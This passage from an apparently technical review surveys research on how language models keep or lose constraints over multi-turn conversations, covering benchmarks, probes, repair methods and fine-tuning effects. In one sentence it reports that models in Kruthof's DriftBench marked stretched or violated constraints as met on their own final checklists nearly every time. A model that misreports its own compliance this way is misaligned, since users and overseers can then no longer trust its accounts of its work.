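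Whether a model passes a scenario evidently depends in part on whose conversation it continues. Chen and colleagues took pairs of models in which one had passed a scenario and the other had failed it, each in its own conversation. When the failing model received the passing model's whole conversation and wrote only the last reply, it passed in 62.5% of cases. When the passing model continued from the failing model's conversation, it failed in 60.4% of cases. When models continued from their own earlier conversations, no verdicts changed.

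Verdicts still changed in 45.8% and 54.2% of cases when only the user's messages were reused, because those messages were reactions to another model's replies. Varshney and Yadav avoid this by scripting the user's messages in advance and letting each model write its own replies. A scripted user is less realistic, however. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, models passed 43.5% of cases when fixed templates supplied the user's information and 36.5% when a simulated user reacted to the models' replies, probably because the templates stated the facts more plainly.

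The measured effect of fine-tuning can depend on whether the conversation history contains the model's own replies or is supplied. Suppose a fine-tuned model writes longer early replies, makes more assumptions in them and then fails at turn 8. A test that uses the model's own replies correctly includes this failure in the harm from fine-tuning. With a supplied history the harm may disappear, which would show that the model can still use a good conversation but no longer produces one. Tests of promises usually need a supplied history, because one version of the model may never make the promise being tested.

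### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A fair comparison gives the original and fine-tuned models the same conversations, in full and with the same chat template. If fine-tuning introduced a new template, the comparison can't separate the effect of the training examples from that of the new markers. The user's messages should also be identical, at least for the main result, which rules out a simulated user that reacts differently to each model.

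Both versions also need a single-turn control. If $S$ is the score when the task comes in one message and $M$ is the score when it is spread over turns, the change in the multi-turn gap is

$$\Delta = (S_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{after}}) - (S_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose a model scores 90 in a single turn and 65 over several turns before fine-tuning, and 80 and 55 afterwards. Its multi-turn score has fallen by 10 points, but the gap is 25 in both cases, so $\Delta$ is 0 and fine-tuning has made the model worse at the task in general. If the later scores were 88 and 50 instead, $\Delta$ would be 13, which would be evidence that fine-tuning had specifically harmed multi-turn behaviour. The calculation becomes misleading when scores are close to zero, because a model that can hardly do the task in a single turn cannot score much lower over several turns. Laban and colleagues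 make this point about the smaller models in their study.

The conversations should include both constraints that the user adds and ones that the user withdraws. If fine-tuning makes a model more obedient in general, the model might follow more of the active constraints but also keep following withdrawn ones. A test with only added constraints would show the improvement and miss the second effect.

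Because both versions are tested on the same conversations, the analysis should compare them conversation by conversation. This removes the noise caused by some conversations being harder than others. Varshney and Yadav do this with a paired bootstrap. They take the difference between the two versions on each conversation, draw a new sample of conversations at random with repeats allowed, and average the differences. They repeat this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

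The precision gained by pairing can change the conclusion. In one comparison of two prompts for the same model, relapse was 0.109 (interval 0.080 to 0.141) with one prompt and 0.162 (0.125 to 0.200) with the other. The paired difference was 0.052 (0.014 to 0.090). Its interval excludes zero, which is evidence of a difference that the two overlapping intervals leave in doubt. For pass-or-fail results, Myung uses McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where one version passed and the other failed.

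Results can vary between runs even when the model and the conversations stay the same. In Varshney and Yadav's experiments, the same untrained Llama model succeeded in 29.0% of 300 conversations in one run and 25.0% in another. It always picked the most probable token, but tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic grew over the turns. Varshney and Yadav therefore compare versions only within the same run. Evaluators also need to repeat runs when models sample their replies at random. *Hy-MultiTurn* ran each model three times, and GPT-5.5 earned 86.1% of the weighted items in at least one run but only 67.1% in all three.

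Fine-tuning is partly random, since the order of the examples and other random choices affect the resulting model. A confidence interval computed over conversations applies only to the one fine-tuned model that was tested. To draw conclusions about the training method, researchers need to repeat the training with a different random seed, as Varshney and Yadav did for Llama but not for their second model, Qwen2.5-7B.

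## Does the model forget, or does it remember and fail to act?

Recall is the ability to restate a constraint on request, and compliance is whether the reply satisfies it. Suppose the model writes a 130-word summary in turn 8 of the residents' conversation, and we then ask it what word limit the user set. If it answers "under 80 words", it could still retrieve the limit but did not apply it. If it has no answer, it may be unable to retrieve the limit. The difference matters when choosing a repair, because a reminder may do little for a model that already recalls the rule. Varshney and Yadav similarly describe tracking and obeying as "separable skills".

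The studies below test models already fine-tuned for chat, and none compares them with their base models. The studies can help locate the failure but can't show that fine-tuning caused it.

### Asking the model to restate the constraint

Asking a model about a constraint also reminds it of the constraint, so a question in the middle of a conversation can change the next reply. *CHARM* (2026), a role-play benchmark, tests whether a model playing a character recognises that a question lies outside the character's knowledge, and separately whether it declines to answer. When GPT-4o received both tests in one conversation, with the recognition question first, it declined much more often. It may have been staying consistent with its previous answer.

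Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, avoid this problem by copying the conversation. In one copy the user makes the next request, and in the other the user asks the model to list its active instructions. Their benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, gives the model one lasting constraint, such as "never recommend any product priced above $50", then continues on the same topic without repeating the constraint. They tested seven model snapshots at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, with 125 tests per model.

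The main score, joint retention, is the percentage of replies that both answer the current request and keep the constraint. It ranged from 62.4% for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and the other five models scored between 90.4% and 98.4%. The average fell only slightly as conversations got longer, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. Scores were lowest for logical rules and highest for remembered facts, although the category averages in the paper's text differ from those in its tables by several points.

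In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model restated the constraint correctly in the other copy. Gemini-3.1-Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but without it the proportion was still 27 of 32 (84.4%).

The model probably kept the constraint in some of these 70 cases, because a reply also fails if it keeps the constraint but answers the request badly. Zhu and Yuan scored the two parts separately in a smaller check of 70 replies. Thirty replies failed the joint test, and 17 of those had kept the constraint.

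The same check raises doubts about the recall question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed the constraint in six of ten cases but restated it in only one. In one example, it obeyed the constraint and then refused to state it, so it had not forgotten the constraint. Gemini-3.1-Pro restated the constraint in none of its ten cases, although in the main test it had done so after 43 of its 47 failures.

A third test covered six models, excluding Gemini, at turns 12, 30 and 50. At turn 50, the models recalled every numerical constraint but obeyed only 79.2% of them. All five failures involved counting something within the reply, such as its words. A model that can't count its own words would also fail in a single turn. The test had no single-turn control, so the failures may have little to do with the conversation.

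### Putting the state back in front of the model

If a model can recall a constraint but doesn't apply it, one remedy is to keep showing it the constraint. Zhu and Yuan add a structured record of the active constraint to every turn. They also rewrite the constraint as a checkable condition and test each reply against it, allowing up to two retries. They compare this method with a single reminder. The table gives joint retention at turn 12.

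| Model | No help | One reminder | Record, checks and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.0% | 65.6% | 78.4% |

The weakest model gained the most, 24.4 points, but restating the constraint produced only part of that gain. On average, the record alone recovered 62% of the lost performance, the rewritten condition added 14%, and the checks with retries added 24%.

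An outdated record can also cause relapse. Zhu and Yuan ran 35 conversations in which the user withdrew or changed a constraint. Models followed the old rule in one conversation when they had no separate record, in 26 (74.3%) when the software kept inserting the old record, and in none when it inserted a corrected one. These models could follow a change stated in conversation, but a record that contradicted the change usually overrode it.

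### Constraints under pressure to improve

*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tests a more demanding kind of request. Its benchmark, DriftBench, has 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget or sample size. The model develops a proposal from the brief. In the single-turn control it writes the proposal at once, while in the pressure condition the user asks for improvements over several turns. The published dataset has 2,146 runs on seven models, but Kruthof's December 2026 revision analyses 2,116 after removing 30 stray pilot runs.

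Models restated the constraints correctly in 97.3% of the final recall tests. The tests were fairly easy because the brief stayed in the conversation and even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the context window. The results therefore rule out missing text as the cause of the failures to follow them, but they are weak evidence about memory over long conversations.

A run counts as "knows but violates" if the model restates the constraints correctly but a judge model gives its proposal less than full marks for following them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of such runs under pressure ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. The label overstates many of these failures, because a proposal that only stretches one constraint also loses marks. Opus found a clear violation in only 8.9% of the runs labelled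 "knows but violates".

Human raters were stricter than the judge models about individual constraints. They found at least one violation in 15 of 41 pressure runs and in 2 of 26 single-turn control runs. These counts support the claim that repeated requests for improvement make proposals depart from the brief more strongly than the headline rates do.

However, some of the departures came before any pressure. Under the Opus judge, Gemini Flash-Lite's departure rate was already 42.1% after its first reply, and it rose to 78.9% after the second and 86.8% after the fifth.

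Kruthof also had models restate the brief after turns 2 and 4. This should have helped all of them if they had lost track of it. Qwen3-235B's rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0%, but Llama-3.3-70B's barely moved, from 93.4% to 92.1%. In 229 cases where a model's final checklist included a constraint that the judge considered stretched or violated, the model marked it as met 223 times and never flagged it as a problem.

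Repeated requests for a more impressive proposal may also conflict with the brief. Some models may have given the latest request more weight than the earlier constraints, and DriftBench can't distinguish this from a failure to apply those constraints.

### When the record is right and the answer is wrong

Kawada's DRIFT-Bench uses puzzles and replaces the judge model with a solver. It is unrelated to Kruthof's DriftBench and to another *DRIFT-BENCH*, which tests how agents handle vague or mistaken requests.

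Kawada ran four open models on 816 scheduling, seating and logic puzzles of four to ten turns, with one to three new constraints per turn. In the repair condition, a solver checks the ledger and the model's answer after every turn. If the ledger contradicts itself, the system sends the model a smallest possible set of conflicting constraints. If the ledger is consistent but the answer violates it, the system sends a more general error message. The model can retry twice.

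Repair raised accuracy by 1.8 to 15.0 points over the best alternative, but many errors remained:

| Model | Turns correct with repair | Remaining errors | Share that were drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 3,970 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.2% | 3,504 | 98.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.7% | 1,775 | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.7% | 2,117 | 99.9% |

The design partly explains the high share of drift. Every puzzle has a solution at every turn, so the ledger becomes contradictory only if a constraint is recorded incorrectly. This was rare even before repair was complete. Across all attempts by Qwen3-8B, the solver found one contradictory ledger and 12,089 answers that broke a consistent ledger.

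Kawada concludes that the models "forget", but the repair prompts contain the ledger, so the earlier constraints are in the model's context when it answers. The models could instead be making errors because it is hard to satisfy many constraints at once. Seating puzzles, where people's positions around a table depend on each other, were the hardest for every model. With repair, gpt-oss-120b solved 36.3% of seating turns and 87.2% of scheduling turns.

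Accuracy also fell as conversations went on, from 93% at turn 1 to 40% at turn 10 for gpt-oss-120b and from 72% to 6% for Qwen3-8B. Kawada attributes this to the growing number of constraints, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. The puzzles gain about 1.7 constraints per turn, so there are about two at turn 1 and 17 at turn 10. If a model satisfied each constraint independently with a probability of 95%, it would satisfy two together 90% of the time and 17 together 42% of the time. At 85%, the figures would be 72% and 6%. Both are close to the observed results, although the calculation assumes that the model handles old constraints as well as new ones.

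### What a linear probe is

Asking a model what it remembers is unreliable because its reply can be wrong for reasons other than forgetting. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) look inside the model instead. They study eight chat models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on two collections of service conversations, MultiWOZ and Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD). In the main task, the model reads a conversation and writes a database query, such as "restaurant; area: west; price range: cheap". The query is correct if it contains the right slots with their current values.

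As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, for every token. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict something about the conversation from one of these vectors. To estimate the probability that a slot $s$, such as price range, is currently in use, the probe calculates

$$p_s = \sigma(w_s \cdot h + b_s)$$

where $h$ is the vector, $w_s$ is a list of weights, $b_s$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the function from the DPO loss. Researchers fit $w_s$ and $b_s$ on labelled conversations without changing the model, and then test the probe on other conversations.

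If the probe predicts well, the vector contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probe might still be relying on general patterns, such as which slots are common. To check this, Dokme and Heck trained small versions of their slot probes on shuffled labels. These had F1 scores of 0.22 to 0.30, compared with 0.39 to 0.45 for equally small probes with the correct labels. (F1 combines missed slots and false alarms into one score, with 1 as the maximum.)

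Showing that a model uses information requires an experiment that changes the model's processing, because a probe can extract information that the model doesn't use. A probe can also fail when the information is present, since the model might store it elsewhere or in a form the probe can't extract.

### Where slots and values can be read

Dokme and Heck compare two places in the conversation. The mention is where the user states a value, such as "west". The decision point is the last position before the model starts writing its query.

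At the decision point, full-size probes detected which slots were in use fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.81, but were much worse at identifying the values. On the same 3,255 examples, probes identified the value correctly 96% to 99% of the time where it was mentioned, but only 18% to 31% of the time at a decision point three turns later.

The probes' high accuracy at the mention is partly trivial because the word appears there. In these models, a position can draw only on earlier text, so later turns can't erase what the model computed at the mention. The low accuracy at the decision point is more informative because the model could have gathered the current values there but apparently didn't, at least in a form the probes could extract.

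The probes identified values more accurately when the model had to produce them next. When Dokme and Heck supplied the query up to the slot name, as in "restaurant; area:", the probes identified the value 62% to 94% of the time. This is consistent with a model that first selects a slot and then retrieves its value. However, names and times remained hard to identify in the one model for which Dokme and Heck break down the results.

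When the user replaces one value with another, both remain readable where the user stated them. Probes at the decision point, however, identified the current value only 51% to 59% of the time on specially written conversations, where guessing would give 50%, and more complex probes did no better. Yet Llama-3.1-70B itself chose the right value in 84% of the same cases, so the probes missed something the model could work out.

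### Blocking and swapping the original mention

Dokme and Heck test whether the model uses the mention by interfering with attention, which lets a model draw on earlier positions when it processes a new one. They stop all later positions from attending to the words that state the value and leave the rest of the conversation available.

The models' accuracy in choosing the right value fell from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking an equally long stretch of other text changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The probes' predictions about which slots were in use also hardly changed, so the blocking mainly removed the value and left the models' information about the slot in place.

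In another experiment, the researchers replaced the models' vectors at the mention with vectors from a matching conversation in which the user had asked for something else. The models then produced the substituted value in 58% to 67% of cases, compared with 9% to 12% without the replacement. The models' answers therefore depend on the content of the original mention, even several turns later. These experiments don't test whether fine-tuning changes how models attend to earlier turns.

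### How a replaced value keeps its influence

A user who first asks for the west of town and then changes to the north leaves both words in the conversation. Dokme and Heck wrote 214 pairs of conversations in which the same two values appear in the same places, and only the final message determines whether the earlier value still holds. They measured the model's preference for the earlier value $v_1$ over the later value $v_2$ as

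$$z = \log P(v_1) - \log P(v_2)$$

Blocking the mention of $v_1$ lowered $z$ by an average of 14.7 when that value was current and by 6.3 when the user had replaced it. The models did respond to the change, because the old mention had less than half as much influence after it, but some influence remained. Part of this remaining influence is unavoidable, since hiding the only mention of a value makes the value less likely whether or not it is current.

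Errors from ordinary simulated conversations give more direct evidence. Dokme and Heck collected cases in which a model's query used a value the user had already replaced, then hid the old mention and had the model write the query again. This corrected 17 of 28 errors by Qwen2.5-7B and 47 of 121 by Llama-3.1-8B. Hiding unrelated text corrected only 3 of Qwen's errors and 8 or 9 of Llama's. In these cases, the old value was evidently still influencing the model, which is a plausible mechanism for relapse. Such errors were fairly rare. Qwen made 29 in 753 opportunities, including one left out of the test because it lacked a suitable control, and Llama made 121 in 884.

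The old mention continued to influence the models after the value changed. Just after the change, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models depended more on the old mention and the other four showed no clear difference. The models hadn't necessarily returned to the old value, because later messages often repeated the new one and the models could still use those repetitions.

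### Why models leave constraints out

Queries that omit a constraint, such as a restaurant search that leaves out the price range, give the most direct answer to this section's question. For each omission, Dokme and Heck check whether the probe detects that the slot is in use and which value the model prefers when given the slot name. They use these two results to sort the omissions into four groups. They also add the missing slot name to the model's query and let the model fill in the value. The last two columns are for Qwen2.5-7B.

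| Group | What the measurements indicate | Omissions | Corrected when given the slot name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The probe doesn't find the slot in use | 230 | 47.8% |
| Binding | The slot is in use, but the model prefers a wrong value | 38 | 13.2% |
| Deployment | The slot is in use and the model doesn't prefer a wrong value | 197 | 93.4% |
| Ambiguous | The measurements are unclear | 222 | 55.4% |

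Deployment omissions are the clearest cases of a model having the information but failing to act on it. They ranged from 11% of omissions in Mistral-7B to 55% in OLMo-2-7B, so no single explanation covers all the models. Structure omissions look more like forgetting, but Qwen2.5-7B supplied the right value in almost half of them once it had the slot name, so the value was often still available.

The high correction rate for deployment omissions is partly a result of the method, because both the grouping and the correction test give the model the slot name. The rate was also much lower for Llama-3.1-8B (48.6%), though still higher than its rate for structure omissions (12.5%).

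### What the controller gains

Dokme and Heck use these results to build a controller that edits the model's query before it reaches the database, without changing the model itself. If the probe gives a missing slot a probability above 70%, the controller adds the slot and takes its value from the user's latest relevant message. If the query contains a slot with a probability below 50%, the controller removes it, unless the user's messages still support it.

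Across five models and 1,000 simulated user goals per model, the controller raised the share of exactly correct queries from 31.8% to 62.1%, and task success from 27.2% to 37.1%. Success rose less because many tasks failed for other reasons, and only 42.3% succeeded even when the software supplied the correct constraints for every query. A separate tracking model trained on the same examples had about the same task success as the controller (37.2%) but wrote fewer exactly correct queries (54.9%).

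Only part of the gain comes from recovering conversational state. Just deleting invalid entries from the original queries raised the share of correct queries to 44.5%, an increase about two fifths as large as the controller's. The probe still contributed, since a version with shuffled probe results did worse in tests on two models.

The controller works best on the failures it was designed to correct. In a replay of omissions from seven models, it restored 83.3% of the deployment cases but only 13.1% of the binding cases. In more than half of the binding cases, the user's visible messages contained no value that the controller's text-matching rules could use.

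## Does fine-tuning make a model worse at long conversations?

Fine-tuning can make a model much worse at following instructions, but few experiments show that it makes models worse at long conversations in particular, and several show an improvement. The results differ partly because the studies compare the fine-tuned model with different baselines.

### Worse than what?

Suppose developers turn a pretrained model into a chat model, and a law firm then fine-tunes the chat model on its own questions and answers. On a test of long conversations, the pretrained model scores 40, the chat model 70 and the law firm's version 60. When each task is given in a single message instead, the law firm's version scores 75. Its long-conversation score is therefore 20 points above the pretrained model's, 10 points below that of its backbone (the chat model) and 15 points below its own single-turn score.

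Comparing a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version measures the combined effect of all training after pretraining, so we can't use it to tell which stage helped or did damage. The pretrained model may also score low just because it doesn't reply in the expected form.

We need to compare the law firm's model with its backbone before we can blame the firm's training. Even then, the 10-point loss is evidence of harm to conversation specifically only if the multi-turn gap also grew.

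Comparing a fine-tuned model's score on long conversations with its own single-turn score measures the gap between them but doesn't show whether fine-tuning caused it, because the gap may have been just as large before fine-tuning.

The single-turn version must also contain the same information. *Found in Conversation* (2026) calls a prompt $q$ information-equivalent to the user messages $u_1, \dots, u_N$ when

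$$I(q) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{N} I(u_i)$$

where $I$ is the information in a message. A union has no order, so the definition suits conversations that only add details. If a user asks for bullets and later drops them, the single prompt also has to make clear which request came last.

### Never taught or lost?

A fine-tuned model may do badly in conversations because it was never trained to converse. In *LIMA* (2023), researchers fine-tuned a pretrained LLaMA model on 1,000 single-turn examples and tested it in ten live conversations. The model could refer back to earlier messages, but in six of the ten it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. When the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model afresh with 30 conversations added to the examples, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

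Thirty conversations are too few to teach much from scratch. *LIMA* concludes that the model learned during pretraining how to hold a conversation, and that a little training brings the ability out. Ten test conversations are weak evidence for this, but the result does show why a low score doesn't prove that fine-tuning made a model worse. To show that the single-turn examples had done so, the developers would have had to find an earlier version of the model that did better in the same conversations.

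Fine-tuning can also make an ability harder to use without removing it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examines general base models further trained on large amounts of code or maths. The specialised models showed low to moderate forgetting, and a manual review of their errors found that they followed constraints, formats and assigned roles less closely. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem, so the models had kept at least some of the ability.

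### Narrow training on questions and answers

The clearest damage comes from training on short factual answers. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small chat models on 9,600 questions and answers about either biomedicine or energy and engineering. Before and after training, they tested each model on IFEval, which gives single-message instructions that a program can check, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. IFEval scores fell by 33 to 62 points (45 on average), while MMLU scores fell by only 0.4 points on average.

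The models had learned to be brief. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the typical reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. One model was asked to write a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. Before fine-tuning, it wrote 155 words and kept to lowercase. Afterward it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", a single sentence that starts with a capital.

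Brevity isn't a simple explanation for the whole decline, since pass rates fell by only 11 points for length limits but by 55 points or more for constraints on structure or content, such as required openings and endings. A model trained like this might well omit "Questions to Dana." from the final summary in the residents' conversation, but it would probably omit it from the first summary too. A test made up only of long conversations would count the final omission as lost state.

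*MathChat* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an older study, found a similar pattern when it compared five 7-billion-parameter models specialised in maths with three general chat models of the same size. On the second follow-up question about a maths problem, the best maths model was right 36.9% of the time and the best general model 13.7%. But most of the maths models did badly when asked for something other than a solution. When asked to write a new problem, four of the five maths models scored between 1.5 and 2.3 out of 5 for following the instruction, while the general models scored between 3.1 and 4.4.

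Liang and colleagues also put the whole dialogue into a single question, the format the maths models were trained on. This improved the models' problem solving but barely changed how well they followed instructions, so the turns themselves were probably not the main obstacle. However, the maths and general models had different backbones, so the study can't separate the effect of maths training from other differences between the models.

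General instruction training before the narrow training may reduce forgetting. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models on five narrow tasks in a row and measured the average loss relative to each starting model. LLaMA-7B lost 31.7% of its reading comprehension score, while Alpaca, a version of it already tuned on general instructions, lost 10.3%. But BLOOM lost 12.0%, less than the 26.8% lost by its instruction-tuned version, BLOOMZ, although BLOOMZ started higher and still finished slightly ahead. None of these tests measured long conversations.

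### TurnWise: the gap at different stages of training

Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, measured the multi-turn gap at two stages of one model's training. They took requests from AlpacaEval, a single-turn test, and added up to seven related exchanges before each. In one conversation, the user asks about memorable game-winning plays and then asks the model to describe the last play of a championship as a sports commentator. GPT-4 wrote all the earlier assistant replies, so every model continues from the same history.

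GPT-4.1 judges the tested model's reply in the conversation against two other replies. The absolute score compares it with GPT-4's reply to the bare request. AlpacaEval compares the tested model's single-turn reply with the same GPT-4 reply, so the difference between the two win rates is the multi-turn gap. The self score compares the reply in the conversation with the tested model's own reply to the bare request, and a score of 50% means the two are equally good.

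The last request in TurnWise always makes sense without the earlier turns, so TurnWise measures whether having those turns in the context makes replies worse. It doesn't test whether a model follows a constraint set earlier or does what it said it would do.

Graf and colleagues started their training experiments from the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They either continued SFT with additional conversations or moved on to DPO, with or without multi-turn examples. They made most of the conversations by placing paraphrases of a request, or related questions, before the request. The "mixed" sets also include self-talk, in which a language model writes the user's messages.

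| Training | Absolute score | AlpacaEval | Gap | Self score | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.0 | 23.9 | −13.9 | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| SFT + 10,000 TurnWise | 24.1 | 25.1 | −1.0 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| SFT + 10,000 mixed | 20.7 | 25.6 | −4.9 | 41.9 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| SFT + 20,000 mixed | 22.2 | 24.8 | −2.6 | 42.7 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
| DPO, single-turn only | 37.4 | 42.8 | −5.4 | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
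| DPO + 10,000 TurnWise | 39.1 | 43.8 | −4.7 | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO + 10,000 mixed | 38.7 | 44.9 | −6.2 | 40.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| DPO + 20,000 mixed | 43.4 | 44.7 | −1.3 | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

The SFT model scored 13.9 points lower in conversations than on single requests. We can't tell whether SFT caused the gap, because nobody gave the pretrained Olmo model the same test.

The next stage, DPO, does have a proper before-and-after comparison. DPO with only single-turn examples made this model better in conversations, raising the absolute score from 10.0 to 37.4 and narrowing the gap to 5.4 points. Adding 20,000 conversations to the DPO data reduced the gap further, to 1.3 points, with almost no loss on IFEval or MMLU.

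Continuing SFT with extra conversations also closed most of the gap, but IFEval fell by 5 to 9 points and MMLU by 4 to 5. The multi-turn format did not cause these drops, since IFEval still fell to 73.0 and MMLU to 59.7 when Graf and colleagues cut the 10,000 mixed conversations down to their first user turn. They suspect that SFT depends more than DPO on the quality of the model that writes the training replies.

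Training on the shortened, one-turn examples raised the self score from 30.1 to 40.2, compared with 41.9 for the full conversations. It also produced about two thirds of the gain in the absolute score. Much of the improvement therefore came from having more chat data of any kind.

The DPO results show that the gap alone can be misleading. Adding single-turn examples widened it from 5.4 to 11.5 points, but the absolute score rose slightly, from 37.4 to 38.6, as did the self score. The gap grew because the single-turn score rose much more, from 42.8 to 50.1.

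The self score stayed below 50% in every version of Olmo, even the one with a gap of only 1.3 points, so the judge preferred each model's single-turn replies to its replies in conversation more often than not. A score above 50% is possible, since the released Qwen 3 8B reached 53.2%. The two measures may disagree partly because the absolute score corrects for reply length, while the self score is a plain win rate and doesn't. The self score may therefore penalise a model more if it writes shorter replies in conversations.

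Replacing GPT-4's earlier replies with ones from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the scores by at most about two points. The models still never had to continue from their own early mistakes, which Laban and colleagues found to be a large part of the problem. Each score comes from one evaluation run, so the smaller differences in the table may not be meaningful.

### Incoherent training conversations

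If training on conversations helps, their quality might matter too. In *ConsistentChat*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) sorted conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations shared by users, by how well they stayed coherent and on topic. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B separately on three sets of about 10,000 conversations, one with high consistency, one with low consistency and one chosen at random.

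Judge models then rated the results from 1 to 10. The consistency score covers replies in role-play and in conversations where the model steers towards a topic. The other two scores come from MT-Eval, which has single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same tasks.

| Training data | Consistency | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 4.87 | 4.86 | 4.38 |
| Low consistency | 5.33 | 6.60 | 6.86 |
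| Random | 6.55 | 7.61 | 7.81 |
| High consistency | 6.70 | 8.04 | 8.03 |

Fine-tuning on even the least consistent conversations improved the pretrained model on average, though generally less than fine-tuning on good ones. It did lower the model's scores in the topic-steering conversations by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

Fine-tuning on high-consistency rather than low-consistency conversations raised the single-turn score by 1.44 points and the multi-turn score by 1.17, so the benefit wasn't specific to multi-turn conversations. The more consistent conversations may simply have contained better replies.

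The Refinement part of MT-Eval comes closer to testing conversational state, because the user keeps adding instructions to a task. The model trained on highly consistent data scored 6.68 on it over several turns, and the one trained on random data scored 6.69. "Consistency" in this study means that a reply fits the flow and topic of the conversation, so a consistent reply can still exceed a word limit set in turn 1.

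Some conversational data made a model worse. Chen, Guan and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen-2.5-7B on LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations between users and many different chatbots. Its consistency score fell from 6.36 to 6.09 and its multi-turn score from 5.83 to 5.74. The damage was mainly general, since the single-turn score also fell slightly and the average over seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and code fell from 60.6 to 37.4. The same data improved the consistency scores of Llama and Mistral models, which had started lower.

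*ConsistentChat*'s synthetic dataset of the same name did best. A large Qwen model wrote all the user's questions for each conversation, then all the replies together, so that early replies could fit later questions. Qwen-2.5-7B had a multi-turn score of 8.38 after training on this data, compared with 7.86 after training on ShareGPT. The large Qwen model was also the only judge, and it may favour its own style.

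### Reinforcement learning on single questions

Reinforcement learning usually rewards one answer to one question. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after such training. They measured how often a model that was told its answer was wrong gave one it hadn't tried yet. The share of new answers fell in every model, from 78.0% to 65.7% in one with 32 billion parameters and from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion. One trained model repeated the same wrong answer every time on about 70% of the problems it failed five times in a row.

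Training on single maths questions raised the share of similar problems that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved within five attempts from 52.3% to 79.7%, but on MMLU the share fell from 75.2% to 66.8%. Whether the training made the model worse therefore depends on the subject and on whether we count repeated answers or solved problems.

Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend including the "try again" message in training, and report that models trained this way solve up to 14% more problems than models given single-turn training. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, object that this comparison gives one model five turns with feedback and gives the other model five independent attempts. In their own experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did about equally well over eight turns with either kind of training.

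They also found that multi-turn training lowered accuracy when the model made eight independent attempts, unless the reward shrank with every extra turn. The model always picked the most probable token in these tests, so the eight attempts should have been nearly identical, and the score is close to accuracy on one attempt. Training may put less pressure on the first answer when the model can still earn the full reward on a later turn. Neither study provides much evidence about commitments, because the first message contains the whole problem and the user adds only that the answer was wrong.

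### Where fine-tuning helped

Training for chat often improves a model's ability to track a changing situation, which is part of keeping conversational state. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by up to 12 changes, such as moving a map from one box to another. The models then had to state what each box contained.

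The study compared base models from the Llama 2, Gemma and DeepSeek families with versions tuned for chat or instructions. The tuned versions did better, and the smaller models tended to gain most. Among models that had already received extra training on code, tuning helped CodeGemma, did not help DeepSeek-Coder, and made some Code Llama models worse. The most accurate model was still a tuned one, Code Llama 70B-Instruct, which scored 64.9% on boxes whose contents had changed at least once.

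All the changes came in one message, so these results show only that chat tuning does not always damage a model's ability to update facts. Kim and colleagues also point out that developers tuned each model family with different methods and data, which could explain why the results differ.

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) directly tested memory across turns in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*. In their benchmark, PrefEval, a user states a preference, such as disliking jazz. After unrelated conversation, the user asks a question that invites a conflicting answer, such as what to do in New Orleans. Without a reminder, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time after ten intervening turns.

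To fine-tune Mistral-7B, Zhao and colleagues first had it answer the questions with a reminder of the preference and no unrelated turns in between. They then removed the reminder, inserted up to ten unrelated turns, and trained the model to give the same answers. They trained on 80% of the topics and tested on the rest. On the new topics, the fine-tuned model followed preferences more often than the original model did with the best alternative, a search tool that found relevant earlier messages. The improvement carried over to conversations with 70 intervening turns, although training had used at most ten. After training, the model also directed more attention to the part of the conversation that contained the preference.

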